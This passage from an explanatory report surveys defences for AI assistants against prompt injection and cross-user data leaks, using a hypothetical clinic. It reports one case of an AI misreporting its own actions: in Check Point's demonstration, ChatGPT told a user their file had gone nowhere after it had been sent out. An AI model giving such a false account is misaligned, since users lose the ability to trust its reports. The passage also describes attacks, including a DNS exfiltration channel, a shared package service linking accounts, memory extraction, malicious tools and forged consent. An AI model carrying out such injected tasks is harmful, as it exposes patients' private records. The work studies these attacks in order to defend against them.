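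On the same measure, success within 100 attempts, the attack rate fell encouragingly and sharply between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, although the scenarios may have changed between the tests. Resistance also differs between vendors, which gives customers a useful choice. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government centre's account of the hidden-attack contest, recommends comparisons of this kind. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that attackers could make DeepSeek's models send out users' login credentials more easily than they could leading US models.

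### Whether a low rate is enough

Developers have a reasonable case for combining imperfect defences. Chen and colleagues regard detectors, filters and restrictions on tools as complements to a trained model. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of attacks and the model follows 5 percent of those that reach it. If the two failures are unrelated, only 0.5 percent of attacks succeed. Each layer also takes attackers time to get past, and many will give up or never try.

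The multiplication fails if the same text can get past both layers. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks did so, even when the researchers combined several detectors. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector could not reject them without also rejecting more genuine ones. Adding another detector of the same type may therefore reduce the rate by much less than multiplication would suggest.

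Willison objects that a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks still fails if an attacker finds one it misses. This matters more for private records than for many other targets, because a clinic can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis the way it can reverse a mistaken booking.

Taken literally, though, a rule that any nonzero failure rate is inadequate would also forbid encryption, because an attacker has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. As *The Attacker Moves Second* points out, breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, whereas a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers no comparable protection. The trained models and detectors tested so far are much closer to the second case, and their failure rates rise when attackers put in more work.

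A lower rate still helps the receptionist's assistant, which must read forms from strangers, but it is a poor reason to give that assistant access to more files. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also don't treat better training as sufficient. They call for system designs that limit what an assistant can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions, because some attacks worked on so many different models.

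## 2025 to September 2026: leaks between accounts through shared memory and shared services

Even a model that ignored every injected instruction could leak Anna's records if the clinic's software put them into another patient's conversation. This can happen when accounts share a memory, a cache or an internal service. From 2025, researchers measured such leaks in assistants' memories. In 2026, the security company Check Point's research group, Check Point Research, published two ways private data could leak from ChatGPT's isolated environments. TLS could not prevent any of these leaks, because the faults were in software that already held the plaintext.

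### How a memory reaches the wrong person

A model does not retain earlier conversations, so developers add a long-term memory. Suppose Anna tells the clinic's assistant that a new tablet makes her dizzy. The software saves a short note about this and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It adds the embedding to an index. When a later message arrives, the software converts that message too, finds the notes with the closest embeddings and puts them in the context window.

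*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses retrieval as

E(q, M) = {(qᵢ, sᵢ) : f(q, qᵢ) is among the k highest scores}.

Here M is the memory, q is the new request, qᵢ is an earlier request stored with its solution sᵢ, and f scores how similar the two requests are. The formula does not depend on who is asking. If the clinic keeps every patient's notes in one index and another patient, Ben, asks whether the same tablet causes dizziness, Anna's note may be the best match. The model then reads it as background to Ben's question and may repeat it. This can happen without Ben doing anything wrong or anyone injecting text.

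The missing condition appears in the work of Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. For a request q from a person π, the retrieval function R should satisfy

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)},

so that it returns a memory m only if π is among the people allowed to read it.

These memories can be personal. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial agents, running 732 multi-turn sessions with each, and found that the agents stored demographic details, family relationships and health information.

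Some organisations deliberately share an assistant's memory among users. Bhattarai and Vu imagine a research group whose assistant records one scientist's preferred crystallography methods in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the assistant may summarise the playbook and reveal unpublished work. Limiting each entry to its author would prevent this, but colleagues could then no longer learn from each other's experience, which is the playbook's purpose.

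### Fifty private requests from a memory of 200

Wang and colleagues tested whether a user could deliberately extract other people's requests from a shared memory. They used two existing assistants, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code, and RAP shops on a simulated website. The researchers filled each assistant's memory with 200 earlier requests, taken from a public intensive-care database and a shopping benchmark. For every new request, EHRAgent retrieved the four most similar records from its memory as examples, and RAP retrieved three.

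The attacker could only send requests, as any user can, so this was direct prompt injection. With 30 attempts, the researchers extracted 50 different requests from EHRAgent's memory (25 percent of it) and 26 from RAP's (13 percent). EHRAgent disclosed everything it had retrieved in 83 percent of attempts, and RAP did so in 87 percent.

The index limited the number of records leaked more than the model did. Thirty attempts on EHRAgent could have retrieved up to 120 different records, but the results overlapped so much that they included only 55, of which the assistant disclosed 50. RAP disclosed 26 of the 27 records it retrieved. In a longer test of 50 attempts on RAP, an attacker who knew how the index ranked records could retrieve 84 instead of 35, although the assistant disclosed a smaller share of them.

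The number of requests extracted depended heavily on the ranking method. EHRAgent normally uses edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. Switching it to embeddings cut the number of extracted requests from 50 to 20 with one embedding model and to 27 with another. Switching RAP from embeddings to edit distance raised its number from 26 to 46. Larger memories generally leaked more requests but a smaller share of the total. EHRAgent disclosed 31 of 50 stored requests and 59 of 500. A developer can therefore reduce the leak by changing the ranking method, but none of the settings tested stopped the extraction.

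Llama 3 70B disclosed only 17 requests when it replaced GPT-4o in RAP. This is weak evidence that Llama is safer, because it completed 8 percent of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with around 40 percent for GPT-4o.

Neither assistant separated its users' memories. Wang and colleagues recommend separating memory by user and by session but did not test this. Their results show how easily a shared memory leaks, but not how many commercial assistants have one.

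Lin and colleagues describe two later attacks on memory. ADAM extracts records, using earlier answers to choose its next query. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts that recover at least one new record, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that most of the memory has leaked. MRM-MIA tests whether a record the attacker already knows is in the memory. At an addiction clinic, confirming that someone's record is there could harm that person even if the attacker learned nothing else.

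### Checking who owns a memory

In October 2026 Mudgal and colleagues published MemLeak, a study of leaks between users of a shared memory. According to Lin and colleagues, the experiments used invented users, and the leaks came from pooled retrieval that returned other people's entries. Three controls each blocked this path: giving every user a separate store, filtering a shared store by owner, and checking the owner of each retrieved entry before the model reads it.

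tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, is less optimistic about late checks. It recommends separating tenants inside the database and warns that filtering after retrieval does not close the gap. MemLeak's result suggests that a late check can work, provided that everything the model reads passes through it. The blog's advice is still sensible for a growing product, because a programmer who adds a new search feature may forget the check, whereas a database can apply its rule to every query. Late filtering also wastes space. If four of the five closest notes belong to other patients, Ben's assistant is left with only one of his.

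Some systems need finer divisions than one store per user. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory in which some entries were meant only for certain software agents. Search by meaning returned forbidden entries in 72 of 164 probes (43.9 percent) and failed to return the right entry in 4 of 28 permitted cases. Requesting an entry by its ID, with an access key for the tenant, returned the forbidden entry in all 164 cases. None of 80 probes crossed the boundary between separate groups of agents, which is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 3.7 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence bound).

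Retrieving the wrong person's record doesn't always change what an assistant does. *Securing the Agent* (2026) counts a leak whenever a search aimed at another tenant's documents returns at least one unauthorised passage, whatever the model does with it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) describes a simulated shop with 53 customers and a memory of 910 past sessions. In 86 of 115 tasks, the five retrieved notes included another customer's record, which would count as a leak by a similar standard. Yet the assistant accessed another customer's data in only one task, as it did without any memory, and its task scores hardly changed. The paper calls this a boundary of the problem, "not evidence that memory is safe there". The records had still reached the context window, where a malicious customer could have tried to extract them.

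In other tests, the same paper examined whether labels in a memory would stop an assistant from misusing someone else's account. These are the numbers of runs with misuse, out of 35:

| What the memory contained | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0 |
| A bare record | 31 | 31 |
| A record with an owner tag | 23 | 28 |
| A tagged record with a caution | 1 | 16 |

The caution helped one model far more than the other. Tags and cautions, like the medical clerk's privacy rules, are not enforced. An ownership check in the retrieval software would keep the record from reaching either model.

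### Separate memories and outside tools

Giving each user a separate memory stops one user from searching another's, but it doesn't control what an assistant sends to its tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a medical appointment and includes health conditions from its stored memories of the patient in the request to the booking service. The paper's attack, SPORE, exploits this sharing. A malicious tool returns injected text that makes the assistant retrieve more of the user's memories and send them to the tool.

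In simulations with an assistant built on GPT-5-mini, SPORE extracted 47.0 percent of the stored records when users triggered the tool only 20 times. A popular tool can receive records from many people. Gao and colleagues showed that its developer could link those records to individual users through OAuth 2.1, a standard for authorising access to accounts. The tool could then build a profile of each person even though every memory was correctly isolated.

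The attacker must control a tool that the assistant uses, so an ordinary patient couldn't do this. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers need to isolate memory and also reconsider how much they trust tools. For example, the clinic's software could limit a booking request to a patient number and a time, so the assistant would have no field in which to put a diagnosis.

### A way out of ChatGPT's code environment

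ChatGPT can analyse a user's files by running Python code in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Custom GPTs can send data to outside services, but ChatGPT is meant to first show the user the data and its destination and ask for approval.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way around both safeguards. The container blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed lookups through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. These lookups can reach outside servers, and the researchers used them to carry data out. ChatGPT did not treat the lookups as sending data to an outside party, so it showed no warning and did not request approval.

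The leak required injected text. A victim might introduce it by copying a prompt that promised better results from ChatGPT, or by opening a custom GPT whose builder had put the text in its instructions. Builders are not supposed to see other people's conversations with their GPTs, so the second route also broke the separation between the builder's account and the victim's.

In the demonstration, a user gave a "personal doctor" GPT a file of laboratory results and described some symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the GPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. An assistant's account of what it has sent therefore cannot replace a record kept by the surrounding software. The researchers could also use the path to run commands inside the container, bypassing the checks on ChatGPT's replies.

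OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already identified the underlying problem. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March.

### The shared package service

On 8 September 2026 Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a second case in which data passed from one ChatGPT account to another. OpenAI had intended to keep the accounts' containers apart, and they could not contact each other directly or freely access the public internet. But according to Gulf News' *Users are urged to be careful about what they connect*, they could all reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages. The containers shared metadata, or descriptive information, through this service, so one account could use it to pass information to another, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers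 read Gmail messages*.

The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. After that, an ordinary message from the victim was enough to trigger the attack. ChatGPT answered the victim's question and also carried out the attacker's task without showing it. In the demonstration, it retrieved data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to a ChatGPT account the attacker controlled.

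eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* notes that the possible loss depended on what the victim's session was allowed to access. Someone who hadn't connected a mailbox could not have lost email this way. OpenAI decommissioned the package service, which removed the shared path but not the possibility of injecting instructions into a session.

A list of approved web addresses, like the one Salesforce adopted, would probably not have prevented this leak, because the data travelled through OpenAI's own systems. Blocking connections between the containers was not enough either, because both could use the same third service. TechRadar also reports Check Point's warning that other AI platforms may have similar weaknesses. That warning is a reason to inspect them, but Check Point's demonstration was on ChatGPT and is not evidence of widespread theft.

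### Leaks that need no injected text

Both ChatGPT leaks depended on injected instructions. An ordinary isolation bug does not, and better resistance to prompt injection won't fix it.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for operations on agents' memories, reports a bug of this kind in its own management interface. A person logged in to manage one agent could approve, reject, forget or merge another agent's memories if they knew the memories' IDs. The cause was a missing permission check, a classic web security fault.

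The repair makes each of these operations check the memory's ID and its agent together. The operations also return the same error message whichever check fails, so an attacker can't use the message to discover which IDs exist. Everyone who manages the system still uses the same access token, so the checks separate agents but not the people in charge of them. The project planned separate permissions for its next version.

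A badly isolated cache could expose the text other people have typed, in addition to leaking information through the speed of replies. Model servers keep intermediate results from earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process those tokens again. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that fragments of one tenant's prompt may reach another tenant if the two share a graphics processor and the server fails to separate or clear this memory. A server process could also carry text from one session into the next if it doesn't clear its temporary storage. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often these leaks happen.

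It recommends planting canary tokens, which are unique invented strings, in one tenant's context and searching for them in other tenants' outputs. This test could reveal a leak without exposing anyone's real data, but only if the canary was among the fragments that leaked.

A semantic cache can leak a whole answer. It saves answers and reuses them when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. If Ben asks almost the same question as Anna, he may receive her answer, including details from her file. The software returns the saved answer without running the model, so no prompt or training could prevent this.

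### Tested and untested repairs

The evidence is much better for ownership checks on memory than for the other repairs:

| Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Separate memory stores or indexes | Blocked pooled retrieval in MemLeak's experiments |
| Filtering a shared store by owner | Blocked pooled retrieval in MemLeak's experiments |
| Checking the owner of retrieved entries | Blocked pooled retrieval in MemLeak's experiments |
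| Putting the tenant's ID in every cache key | Recommended by tianpan.co, without a test |
| Separating or clearing model-server memory | Recommended in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, without a test |
| Removing a service shared between containers | OpenAI did this, but no follow-up test is public |

A cache key is the label software uses to find a saved answer, not an encryption key. If the label includes the patient's number, Ben's question can't match an answer saved for Anna. The clinic would save less computation, though, because even a question about opening hours would need a separate saved answer for each patient. It could keep a shared cache for answers that used no patient data, but the software would need a way to identify those answers.

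Ownership checks also depend on every memory having a clear owner. Suppose the assistant combines Anna's note and Ben's into a general lesson about dizziness. Lin and colleagues say that such a summary needs its own check, covering all the entries that contributed to it. FIDES applies the same principle by limiting combined data to people who may read every source.

Combined memories are also harder to delete. *FORGETMENOT* found that complete deletion substantially reduced leakage, but all five commercial agents it audited still revealed some information afterwards. Lin and colleagues explain that a deleted entry can survive in summaries, search indexes and shared copies.

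LinEra, another system in their survey, records everything the model could see when it wrote a memory. Deleting a message then makes every memory derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1 percent of the messages erased 73.0 percent of the derived memories when each memory summarised a whole session, but 3.8 percent when each covered only four messages. The assistant's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the long summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the short ones. A clinic that kept its notes short and drew each from a single patient's messages would therefore find it easier to check who may read a note and to delete it without losing much else.

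## 2025 to 2026: permission checks, restricted modes and human approval

The contest's medical clerk had two privacy rules in its prompt and a lookup tool that accepted any patient's number. A real clinic could fix this by having ordinary software choose the file based on who has logged in. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and vendors also developed tool policies, restricted modes and approval prompts, which set limits outside the model.

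In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, so organisations have to limit its consequences by design. David C advises designers of assistants with tools to assume that an attacker could gain direct access to those tools. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

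David C also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

The original clerk did not meet this standard, because anyone with direct access to its lookup tool could have requested all 100 records, one number at a time.

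### The clerk repaired

In a repaired version, a request would go through these steps:

1. The patient logs in, and the clinic's server opens a session, a record on the server that links this browser to one patient.
2. The patient asks a question, and the model writes a tool call to fetch "the current patient's file". The tool has no field for a patient number.
3. The server reads the patient number from the session and adds it to the database query.
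4. The database applies its own rule and returns only rows that belong to that patient.

An attacker might still persuade the model that they are a doctor, but the tool would return the attacker's own file.

The fourth step uses row-level security, a database feature that tests every row against a rule before returning it. Here the rule would require the row's patient number to match the current patient's. The database applies this rule even if a programmer forgets to filter a query or the model writes the query itself. The server has to set the current patient correctly for each request, because programs often reuse one database connection for many people. Administrator accounts can usually bypass these rules, so the assistant must not connect through one.

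One small disadvantage of leaving the patient number out of the tool call is that attacks become harder to detect. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal them. If the clinic kept the number in the call and rejected mismatches, each rejection could serve as an alarm. Without the number, the clinic would have to look for suspicious requests in the conversations.

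### Passing a patient's authority to other services

The clinic's laboratory results and prescriptions may be on separate services that have no access to the web session. The assistant can connect to them with a delegated access token, a signed credential, usually valid for a short time, that can identify the patient, the assistant acting for the patient and the operations it may perform. Each service checks the token before answering. Giving the assistant one account that can open everything would be the simplest way to connect the services, but it would bring back the confused deputy. The clinic's software should hold the token outside the context window so that injected text can't make the model reveal it.

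*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends narrowing permissions each time one agent passes work to another. A booking agent would receive permission only to book one appointment, not to do everything the patient is allowed to do. The report also recommends checking permission again at every privileged action, because it may have changed since the task began. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for it, so that the logs show which agent acted.

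Documents need a similar check. In permission-aware retrieval, the search software removes documents that the person asking may not read before it passes any text to the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that checking one person is not enough when the answer will go to someone else. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the software should retrieve only documents that both of them may read. For a set of participants P, a document d qualifies only if

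P ⊆ readers(d).

This would stop an email from Bob that makes Alice's assistant include her private files in the reply. But the assistant also couldn't help Alice tell Bob anything new from those files until she gave him access. The paper applies the same rule to models trained on an organisation's documents, because they may repeat what they have learned, but acknowledges that there may be no model every participant is allowed to use.

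### When a doctor's session reads planted text

The repaired clerk handles some attacks much better than others:

| Attack | Effect on the repaired clerk |
|---|---|
| A patient asks for Anna's file | The tool returns the attacker's own file |
| Anna's session reads text planted by an outsider | The text can reach Anna's file but nobody else's |
| A doctor's session reads planted text | The text can reach every file the doctor may open |
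| Someone logs in with Anna's stolen password | The software treats the attacker as Anna |

The most serious remaining problem is prompt injection during a doctor's session. Suppose Dr Ruiz asks the assistant to summarise a referral letter that contains injected text. The assistant is using Dr Ruiz's valid token, so the database correctly returns any file that Dr Ruiz is allowed to read. If the assistant can also send email, the injected text may cause it to send those files to a stranger.

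Bhattarai and Vu propose a gate for tool calls. The model chooses from a finite list of actions, and ordinary code allows or denies each one after checking the user's identity and the scope of the session. If the code is correct and every action passes through it, no output from the model can cause a forbidden action. But the gate does not prevent harm from permitted actions, which for Dr Ruiz include opening files and sending email.

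When Dr Ruiz opens Anna's chart, the clinic's software could issue a token that gives access only to that chart, so text planted in Anna's letter could expose only Anna's records. A search for every patient who takes a recalled drug would need wider access, and the clinic could disable outgoing messages while the search ran. FIDES could also use its information-flow labels to block an email to an unauthorised recipient.

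The recommendations here for session-bound identity, row-level security and delegated tokens are based on how these controls work, without measured attack success rates. If the check is correct and the assistant can't bypass it, the wording of an attack makes no difference. A clinic would still have to test its own setup for mistakes, such as a forgotten table or an account with too much access.

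### Can a model track who may see what?

The clinic might not need such checks if models could reliably keep track of each user's permissions. But Reid and colleagues write that leading models "systematically fail" tests of this, and cite two studies. The older one, which first appeared in 2023, found leaks in roughly 40 percent of tasks that involved summarising a meeting for several people, even when the prompt included privacy instructions. Because of the study's age, the figure is weak evidence about current models.

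In the newer study, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models. In the access-control test, each model's context window held protected information, such as salary data, and a list of who was allowed to see it. Simulated users then asked for the information over up to ten turns. Some attackers falsely claimed authorisation, applied pressure or played a role. The test used no planted text, so it resembles the example of the clerk's malicious patient more than that of the doctor's referral letter.

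The privacy score measures how well a model withheld the information from unauthorised users, and the utility score how often it served authorised ones. Both run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a perfect privacy score, but it often refused people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 best balanced protecting privacy with answering those people. "Systematically fail" is therefore too harsh a description of the strongest models in this test, though even a model that scored 98 would protect medical records poorly.

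Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. In a separate comparison of the same conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 after its first reply to 77.8 after its last. Testing only the first answer would have missed most of these leaks.

GPT-5.2's perfect score did not hold when Yang and colleagues repeated the conversations without the other users. Alone with the attacker, the model leaked data in 32 percent of the 216 conversations. The researchers suggest that the legitimate users' requests had served as reminders of the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked less when alone with the attacker. A patient at the clinic normally talks to the assistant alone, so the group test's perfect score would have been badly misleading.

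In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) ran the same test with controls outside the model. Their software works out each user's permissions in advance, gives each user a separate model session, and blocks any reply that contains a protected string the user may not see. They recorded no leaks with any of the four models they tested. With a DeepSeek model, the share of authorised users who got their information rose from 59.7 to 98.9 percent.

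The result of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because the blocking software has the list of protected strings and the scoring counts a leak only when one of those strings appears in a reply. A paraphrase could get past both. In the DeepSeek test, 6.8 percent of the draft replies contained a protected string before the final check, so the model still had access to information that some users should not receive. The repaired clerk's database would have withheld that information from the start. The gain in utility is more persuasive, because better blocking alone could not have produced it.

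### Progent's tool policies

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that applies the principle of least privilege by limiting an assistant to the tool calls its current task needs. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs, such as a rule that might allow Slack messages to one named person. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

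A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes allowing the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains injected text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Forwarding would need permission to send email, which the policy doesn't include.

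The danger is that the injected text could also fool the policy model into adding that permission. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the software applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that can test logical statements for every possible input, checks this condition. A policy that fails the check would allow something new, so it needs approval from a person or under a preset rule. Changes that only narrow the assistant's permissions can take effect automatically.

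Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on assistants with tools:

| Test | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, first policy never changes | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, software approves every expansion | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
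| ASB, software approves every expansion | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Approving every expansion gave better security than never changing the policy, probably because the updates also narrowed permissions as the assistant learned more. With Progent, the assistant could complete about as many ordinary tasks as before, unlike with CaMeL in the three outside studies. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

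Progent also helped models that already resisted injection. Attacks on an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. This supports using tool policies alongside a model that resists injection, but the benchmarks' standard attacks are a weaker test than the adaptive attacks that defeated many filters.

The design assumes an honest user, so these results don't apply to the attack on the medical clerk, where the user is the attacker. If a malicious patient asked for Anna's file, the policy model might write a rule that allowed the lookup. The clinic could prevent this with a fixed Progent policy that restricts lookups to the logged-in patient, as the repaired clerk's session check does. Fixed policies take priority over anything the model writes.

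*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent doesn't address attacks on the text of an answer, and that its guarantees depend on people writing correct policies. It also warns that hostile tool results could make the update mechanism loosen the rules. This warning seems to concern a version of Progent without the expansion check, but it still applies if the clinic approves every expansion automatically, as Shi and colleagues did in most of their tests.

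### Meta's Rule of Two

Progent decides about individual tool calls. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead limits the combination of powers an assistant has. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
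- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the assistant. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's email. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A, or work without the user's real inbox, which removes B. Alternatively, it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C. An assistant may also change its capabilities during a session. It could first read the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

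The rule is easy to apply during design, but Meta reports no experiment that tests it. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects to each version of the email assistant, arguing that attackers often take over trusted senders' accounts, that an assistant without access to the inbox is much less useful, and that approval shifts the burden to the user. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram from Meta's post that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". Meta is more cautious in the post's text, where it warns that a user may blindly confirm a request and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

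Like the trifecta, the Rule of Two works less well when users need protection from each other. One of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private information. It asks a person to confirm bookings and payments, and it opens only web addresses from trusted sources. These limits would help against a hostile web page, but they would not have stopped the leak from Tenable's travel assistant. The clinic would still need the session check even if its assistant followed the rule.

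### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes several of ChatGPT's ways to send data out. It was first available to organisations, through versions of ChatGPT including one for healthcare. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts. The company says most users don't need it.

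According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, when the setting is on, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages held on OpenAI's network. It may not show images in ordinary answers, and can't download files for analysis. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, and prevents code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor from using the network. Users can still upload files and share conversations, and ChatGPT's memory works as before.

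These limits are enforced checks, so injected text can't get the model to bypass them. Blocking images would close the route that attackers used in many early leaks. But OpenAI says the setting doesn't keep injected text out of cached pages or uploaded files, and can't guarantee that data won't leak. A block on outside connections also wouldn't necessarily stop an internal leak like the one through ChatGPT's shared package service.

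For an organisation, connected apps are the largest gap in Lockdown Mode. In workspaces run by an administrator, the mode doesn't automatically disable them, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any action that changes data if an attacker might see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, but it can still supply the private data that an attacker wants. An app can't override the permissions in the system it connects to, so Dr Ruiz still couldn't use ChatGPT to open files that the clinic's own permission rules block.

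Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which has a separate setting for the websites it may contact. OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk". Lockdown Mode plausibly helps, but neither the announcement nor the help page gives an attack success rate for it.

### Asking a person first

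Many assistants ask for the user's approval before acting, and vendors let users decide how often. Codex combines approval settings with fixed policies and a sandbox enforced by the operating system, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In Codex and in Copilot CLI, a coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, a user can approve one action or grant a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer. Google Cloud's agent platform checks tool calls automatically before running them.

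Anthropic's Claude Code, another coding assistant, has an auto mode in which a language model decides whether to approve each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial systems and found that such a reviewer was often the only alternative to asking the user, and that users might have little or no control over it. Automated review avoids user fatigue, but Bhattarai and Vu point out that a language model reading the same mixed text as the assistant can be manipulated in the same way, so its approval protects less well than a fixed rule.

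An approval step also has to verify that the approval came from the user. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Manifold Security had found a weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could imitate the user's consent and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw more severe when the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant then read the data silently.

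### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests may stop reading them. Researchers call this approval fatigue, and their evidence for it is suggestive but mostly indirect.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents' handling of files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36 percent. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script may contain any code. Some reports involved both problems. The study can't show how common blind approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

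*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines more than growing trust. Refusals can also be unclear. After one participant refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Software that treats every approval or refusal as a considered preference may therefore infer the wrong rule from them.

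Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not show this information. If the clinic's assistant asks to email a summary to a laboratory, the receptionist can't judge the request without knowing whose files went into the summary. An approval request that named those patients would be more useful than one that showed only the recipient and subject line.

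Asking people for approval less often should also help. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of policy updates would have needed approval, because the software could apply the others safely. Human review reduced the attack success rate to zero in these tests, but a receptionist at the end of a long shift may be less careful than a reviewer in an experiment.

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests each reviewer handles and saving human review for actions that are risky or hard to reverse. They also suggest mixing known bad requests with real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. The clinic could do this with invented patients to measure how much protection its own approval prompts provide.
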